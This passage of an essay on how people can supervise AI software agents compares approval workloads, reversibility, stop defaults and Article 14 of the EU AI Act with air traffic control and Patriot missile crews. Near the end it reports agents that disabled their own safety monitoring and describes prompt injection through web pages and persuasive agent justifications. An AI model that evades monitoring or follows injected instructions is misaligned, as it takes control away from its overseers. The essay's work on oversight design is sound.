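Being slightly under the limit isn't enough either. If requests arrive at random and the supervisor is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is roughly

*s* × *ρ* / (2 × (1 − *ρ*))

With seven agents, *ρ* is 0.7 and the average wait is 35 seconds. With nine agents, *ρ* is 0.9 and the average wait is 135 seconds. A supervisor with nine agents can answer all the requests but will often answer urgent ones too late.

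### Comparing the remedies

The remedies below would each make the supervisor's job manageable, but they fail in different ways. The figures apply to the same 20 agents, and the shares are invented.

| Remedy | Effect on the supervisor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the riskiest fifth of actions | 48 requests an hour, or 24 minutes of work | The filter may let a dangerous action through |
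| Limit each supervisor to seven agents | 84 requests an hour, or 42 minutes of work | The company needs almost three supervisors for 20 agents |
| Make actions reversible and check a quarter of them afterwards | 60 checks an hour, or 30 minutes of work | Somebody still has to notice the mistake in time |
| Stop when nobody answers | Still 120 minutes of requests, but missed ones cause delay instead of harm | Idle agents create pressure to approve faster |

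Having agents ask for approval less often is probably the best place to start. It saves time and makes each request more worth reading. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the filter removes only harmless ones, 5% of the remaining requests will be dangerous. Those requests will be harder, though, and if each takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the supervisor will be busy 48 minutes an hour. The filter also needs checking, because an action it wrongly approves never appears on the supervisor's screen, much like the low-altitude warnings that the FAA blocked at Guam.

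The requests could also be graded, as in the proposals for conflict alerts. An agent could carry out and log a minor change, ask about a larger one when convenient, and interrupt the supervisor only for something urgent or irreversible. Asking for approval of a whole plan would reduce requests further, but the agent would need new permission to depart from it.

A limit on the number of agents is easy to enforce but crude, because one agent rewriting a payment system may need more attention than ten agents correcting spelling. The FAA's alert threshold for sectors is a better model because it reflects workload. A company could likewise hold back new tasks when its supervisors' queues get long.

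Making an agent's actions reversible gives people more time to override them, which air traffic control can rarely do. An agent can work on a copy of a database, save a message as a draft or delay a payment for an hour. Suppose 1% of actions would each cause $10,000 of damage. Without checks, the expected cost is $100 per action. If people catch 80% of the mistakes before they become permanent, and reversing each one costs $100, the expected cost falls to about $21. If they catch only 20%, it falls to about $80. Reversibility therefore helps little unless people or software are looking for mistakes. Some harms, such as a leaked password or a patient's missed treatment, can't be undone at all.

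The last remedy concerns what happens when the human supervisor does not respond. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines a human as "in the loop" if the action stops when the person does nothing, and "on the loop" if it goes ahead. Stopping is usually the better default for software, since leaving a file unedited rarely hurts anyone, but it can be the worse one in missile defence or when malicious software is spreading through a hospital.

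Stopping halfway through a job can also be dangerous, for example when an agent has moved half of a company's customer records. An agent could follow a rule similar to the British one that controllers must ensure separation. It would act without permission only when a step would leave the system in a safe state even if the supervisor never replied, and would ask before taking any other step.

None of these remedies replaces the others. A reasonable combination would let agents do reversible work without asking, require approval for the rest, make them stop if nobody answers, and limit the number of agents so that supervisors can answer within a minute or two.

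### Who should yield when seconds count

TCAS shows that a machine's instructions can safely take priority over a person's, but it was given that priority under unusual conditions. The Patriot missile system had much the same authority in practice in 2003, although it did not meet most of those conditions.

| Condition | TCAS | Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 | A general software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
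| People have no time to check the decision | Usually true | True of many ballistic missiles, less so of the Tornado | Seldom true |
| It can do only a few things | Climb, descend or level off | Fire or hold fire | Almost anything its permissions allow |
| Tests covered realistic situations and led to fixes | Mostly, though some fixes took years | Tests found misclassification that developers didn't fully fix | Hard to establish, and each new version reopens the question |
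| A mistake usually does little harm | Yes, because most advisories move an aircraft a few hundred feet | No | Depends on the action |
| People know when they may refuse | Yes, since the 2003 rule | Crews had a veto but learned to trust the system without question | Depends on the operator's procedures |

The fourth condition, that mistakes are minor, is easy to overlook. Pilots can follow TCAS without debate partly because an unnecessary climb does so little harm. People should have far stronger evidence before they defer to a machine whose mistakes are lethal or permanent, even if it is as accurate as TCAS.

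The machine should be compared with the person who would override it, in the same few seconds and with the same information, not with people on average. If that person would block more good actions than bad ones, weighted by the harm involved, the machine should have priority. This has to be measured with people like those who would actually supervise the machine.

Some narrow forms of cyber defence could meet these conditions. Suppose software is only allowed to disconnect an employee's laptop for ten minutes when it detects files being encrypted very quickly. People can't react in time, the action is mild, and it ends by itself. Testers can run thousands of real and false attacks against the software. An analyst should be able to reconnect the laptop for a good reason, such as a doctor using it during an operation, but shouldn't have to approve the disconnection first. The case is much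 weaker for a general agent with the administrator's password, even if it is excellent at spotting attacks.

The order of authority also has to be clear before an emergency. The Überlingen collision happened because two crews followed different authorities. The same problem can arise in software if an agent shuts down a server to contain an attack while an engineer restarts it because customers are complaining. Either action alone might be acceptable, but together they could spread the infection. The team should decide beforehand whether the agent or the engineer has priority, for how long, and who announces that the emergency is over.

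### Where the comparison with aviation fails

TCAS deals with one kind of problem, which engineers can describe with a few numbers and simulate in millions of encounters. Nobody has a similar model of everything a software agent might meet in an office. Supervisors can partly make up for this by limiting an agent's permissions, even though they can't limit its abilities. An agent that can read invoices and draft payments, but not send them, has a fairly small set of possible mistakes. This safeguard weakens as agents receive more permissions, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. For example, reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the file is not.

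Software agents also change much faster than TCAS, since a company may replace the model behind an agent every month or two. The slow pace of change in TCAS left a known fault in cockpits for years, but it also gave pilots and instructors time to learn what the equipment would do. A supervisor may trust an agent because of how an earlier version behaved.

Testers need about 30,000 independent tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. A person would need years to do that many, but computers can do them in days, so a company could repeat the test for every version. It is harder to make the tasks resemble the real work, including the cases nobody expected. Patriot's developers also ran tests, but in the war the system faced a mix of targets that its designers hadn't anticipated.

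Another difference is that TCAS gives a short command, while a software agent can write three persuasive paragraphs about why it should delete a folder. A fluent explanation may make supervisors as willing to accept a bad action as a good one, when it ought to help them tell the two apart. Supervisors should therefore see evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a list of the files it would change, the results of tests run by separate software, or the original instruction.

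The most serious difference is that some agents have interfered with oversight. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported OpenAI's account of agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. TCAS can be wrong, but it can't turn off the controller's conflict alert. Aviation does have some experience of losing alarms because people turned them off, as the FAA did with the low-altitude warnings at Guam. ICAO's principle of keeping collision avoidance independent is a good starting point. The monitor should run on separate systems that the agent has no permission to change, and people should regularly send it a harmless test event to check that it still raises an alert. These measures are only a partial answer if the agent might be able to get permission indirectly.

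Attackers can make supervision harder by hiding instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, or by flooding a security team with alerts to hide a real attack. Missile crews are a better guide here than civil controllers, who seldom have to worry that traffic is trying to deceive them. Their experience supports keeping several independent ways to identify a threat, because the missile crew in the Tornado case had very little information to identify the aircraft once its transponder stopped answering.

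Controllers and pilots also have institutions that most agent supervisors lack. They hold licences, train in simulators, and use standard phrases. Serious accidents lead to public investigations. A developer can start supervising agents after installing a program, and a company may tell nobody when an agent causes damage. Hawley includes air traffic control facilities among the "high-reliability organisations" that stay alert to possible failure, and he says Patriot units didn't qualify.

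Companies could build some of this cheaply. They could require people to pass a practical test before supervising agents that handle money or safety, and agree on one stop command that works for every agent. They could also report serious failures to a shared database, like the repository in the Senate's draft for the military. Voluntary reports alone would miss a lot, as they did before the Washington collision. Software agents can keep complete logs, so companies could search them for near misses instead of waiting for someone to admit to one. Privacy and trade secrets would limit how much companies could share.

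People who supervise software agents have an important advantage over air traffic controllers because most of their agents can stop. A company loses this advantage if it sets up its agents so that stopping is expensive or dangerous.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of these ideas into law for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used.

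The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

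For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These provisions cover information, competence and the power to act quite well. The requirement to stop in a safe state is especially good, because stopping an agent that has moved half of the customer records could do more harm than letting it finish. The instruction to stay aware of over-reliance is weaker. Patriot crews might have understood the danger in principle and still fired, since all their training taught them to trust the system.

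The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Companies can use the time to test whether their supervisors catch planted mistakes. They would learn more from this than from a written oversight policy.

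Many agents will stay outside Article 14 even then. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a general coding agent isn't automatically high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes. An agent that defends a military network would fall outside both Article 14 and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of systems for each supervisor. A supervisor with 20 agents could have excellent training, a clear display and a working stop button for each agent, and still receive twice as many requests as anyone could review. A regulator could argue that this oversight isn't effective, but would have to examine the supervisor's workload to prove it.
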